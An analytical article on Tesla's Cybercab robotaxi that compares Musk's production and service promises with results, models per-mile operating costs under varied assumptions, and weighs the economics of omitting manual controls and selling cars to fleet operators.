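Tesla designed the Cybercab for a new way of building cars, the "unboxed" process, which it presented to investors in 2023. In an ordinary factory, workers weld the whole body together, paint it, and then fit the seats, dashboard and wiring through the door openings, so only a few people or robots can reach inside at once.

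In the unboxed process, separate teams finish large sections of the car at the same time. The seats go onto the floor section while it is still open on all sides, and the factory joins the sections near the end of assembly. The Cybercab's structure suits this approach because the top of the battery case is also the cabin floor.

Tesla expected the process to cut production costs by as much as half. The saving depends on the car's sections lining up accurately, because workers discover a bad joint after the seats and wiring are in place, when it is expensive to repair. Tesla has not published enough about the Austin line to show how closely it follows the original plan or what each car costs to build.

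#### The next factories

Tesla plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. In November it announced a €3 billion expansion of its Berlin plant, including a facility that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reported.

A million cars a year is 50 times the entire fleet Waymo hopes to have by the end of 2027. Tesla would need driverless service in many more cities, or a large number of buyers, to use them all.

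### Tesla's promises and what happened

In October 2025, Musk expected Tesla to have no safety drivers in large parts of Austin by the end of that year, and to operate in "about eight to 10 metro areas", according to Quartz's *Tesla’s record quarter comes with a cost*. Longport noted that this was already a retreat from an earlier goal of reaching half the American population. Tesla also planned to start building the Cybercab in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to CBT News' *Tesla posts record Q3 revenue, profit falls short of expectations*, to reach volume production that year.

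| Promise | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercab production before 2027 | October 2024 | First production car in February 2026 |
| Price under $30,000 | October 2024 | Not yet tested by public sales |
| No safety drivers in large parts of Austin by end of 2025 | October 2025 | First few driverless cars around the turn of the year |
| Eight to ten metro areas by end of 2025 | October 2025 | Seven in July 2026, one of them with safety drivers |
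| Start of Cybercab production in second quarter of 2026 | October 2025 | Kept |
| Volume production in 2026 | October 2025 | 1,107 cars on the Texas list by 26 November |
| Service in Dallas in November 2026 | October 2026 | Kept |
| First customer deliveries by end of 2026 | October 2026 | No sign of any by early December |

Tesla has met its recent dates for starting production and service but missed its targets for how widely it would offer driverless rides. Start dates are easier to meet because one finished car or one open city is enough. Tesla could claim to have reached "volume production" because the term is vague, but most people in the car industry would not use it for a thousand or so cars.

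The Berlin plan combines a start date with a very large number. On this record, the start date deserves more confidence than the number.

### What a mile costs

Some of a robotaxi's costs, such as electricity and wear, rise with every mile. Others, such as cleaning, are about the same each day however far the car drives, so their cost per mile falls as the car drives more.

Waymo's figures give a reasonable estimate of how far a busy robotaxi drives. Fifty million miles a quarter across 4,000 cars is about 136 miles a day each, rounded to 140 in the table. The electricity use and car price come from Tesla. The other figures are illustrative assumptions, because Tesla does not publish these costs.

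| Cost | Assumption | Cents per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 165 watt-hours a mile, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | 2.5 |
| The car | $30,000, lasting 300,000 miles | 10 |
| Tyres and repairs | 5 cents a mile | 5 |
| Cleaning and charging labour | $14 a day | 10 |
| Insurance | $14 a day | 10 |
| Remote staff | One employee per 40 cars, day and night, at $35 an hour | 15 |
| Total | | 52.5 |

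Passengers do not pay for all of these miles. Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California were empty, as cars drove to a pickup, a charger or a busier area. If 45% of a Cybercab's miles are empty, a cost of 52.5 cents per mile becomes 52.5 ÷ 0.55, or about 95 cents, per paid mile.

Tesla charged a flat fare of $4.20 when it opened the Robotaxi service in 2025. At that fare, a four-mile ride would bring in $1.05 a mile, and Tesla would make about 10 cents a mile before paying for depots, software development or head office staff.

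The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per paid mile |
|---|---|
| No change | $0.95 |
| Electricity at twice the price | $1.00 |
| Car costs $25,000 | $0.92 |
| Car lasts 150,000 miles | $1.14 |
| Only 20% of miles are empty | $0.66 |
| Car drives 70 miles a day | $1.59 |
| One remote employee per 100 cars | $0.79 |
| One remote employee per 10 cars | $1.77 |

The price of the car gets most of the attention, and Musk has sometimes suggested about $25,000, according to Electrek. That would save only 3 cents a paid mile. Electricity matters just as little. The result depends mostly on how busy the cars are, how many miles they drive empty, and how many people Tesla needs to watch over them. (Insurance would probably fall somewhat for a car that drove less, so the figure for 70 miles a day is a little too high.)

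Staffing costs also depend on the quality of the software. At the same wage, a safety monitor in every car, day and night, would cost $6 per mile driven, or almost $11 per paid mile, which is more than any saving on the vehicle could offset. If the cars got stuck often enough to need one remote employee for every ten cars, they would also lose money at the fare above.

Musk's long-term figure of 20 cents a mile looks very optimistic. With 45% of miles empty, electricity and the car alone come to nearly 23 cents per paid mile. If he meant each mile driven, with or without a passenger, those two costs leave 7.5 cents a mile for everything else. Tesla might reach 20 cents with cheaper cars that last much longer and need hardly any staff, but it has not shown that it can do any of this.

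### What leaving out the controls saves

Leaving out the steering wheel, pedals and mirrors saves some parts and assembly work. If this cuts the cost of each car by $1,000, the saving over 300,000 miles is a third of a cent per mile.

The same $1,000 would pay for only five $200 tows. If a Cybercab needed a tow more than once every 60,000 miles in situations where a person could have driven a Model Y away, leaving out the controls would cost more than it saved. That does not include the time the car spends out of service or the delay to everyone stuck behind it.

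A Cybercab is also harder to resell. Tesla could sell an old Model Y robotaxi as an ordinary car, but only buyers with a use for a driverless two-seater would want a Cybercab. If a car with controls sold for $5,000 more at the end of its life, the difference would be five times the assumed saving on parts.

The financial argument is stronger for the whole design, because a small car with two seats needs fewer parts, less material and a smaller battery. But if a driverless Model Y cost $10,000 more to build and lasted as long, the difference would add only about 6 cents per paid mile. Most of a robotaxi's savings come from having no paid driver, and those savings also apply to a driverless Model Y.

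Two seats also mean that a group of three needs a second Cybercab or a larger car. This is a small problem while Tesla also has Model Ys, which made up about half of its Texas fleet in mid-November. It could send a Model Y to a family and a Cybercab to someone travelling alone. In a city with only Cybercabs, Tesla would have to turn those groups away or pay to run two cars for one trip.

Saving 6 cents a mile would add up to a lot of money if Tesla eventually builds hundreds of thousands of Cybercabs. A Cybercab that drove 77 paid miles a day would save about $1,700 a year, and a fleet of 100,000 would save about $170 million. But at the present fleet's size, Tesla would gain far more from reducing empty miles and remote help than from removing the pedals.

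### Selling Cybercabs to other operators

Tesla has an online contact form for companies that might buy Cybercabs for their fleets, Jewiss reported. Its compliance guide for the car says a new Cybercab may show a few miles on the odometer at delivery, which suggests that Tesla was preparing to hand cars over to customers, but it had not announced a fleet buyer by the launch.

In October, every car from the Texas line was still going to Tesla's own service. Hogan pointed out that Musk's plan to keep most of the cars differed from his earlier pitch, in which owners would earn money by sending their cars out.

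In July Musk said he expected demand to far exceed supply and ruled out partnerships with other ride-hailing platforms in the short term, according to Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Waymo's passengers in Austin and Atlanta, by contrast, book its cars through Uber.

Keeping the cars makes sense if Tesla thinks it can earn more from rides than from a sale, but it ties up a lot of money. At $30,000 each, a full year's output of 125,000 cars would be worth $3.75 billion, more than five times Tesla's operating profit in the third quarter. *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this profit fell 56% from a year earlier as spending on AI and robots rose. Selling the cars to fleets would bring in cash immediately and leave the buyer with the risk of too few riders.

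A buyer would take on other risks. It could clean and charge the cars itself, but it would depend on Tesla for the driving software and probably for remote help. If either became too expensive or stopped working, it could not put a human driver in a Cybercab. In Texas, an outside operator would need its own authorization to carry passengers commercially. It would also have to consider what the cars would be worth if NHTSA decided they did not meet federal standards. A sensible buyer would ask Tesla to cover that risk in the contract, or wait for the audit to finish.
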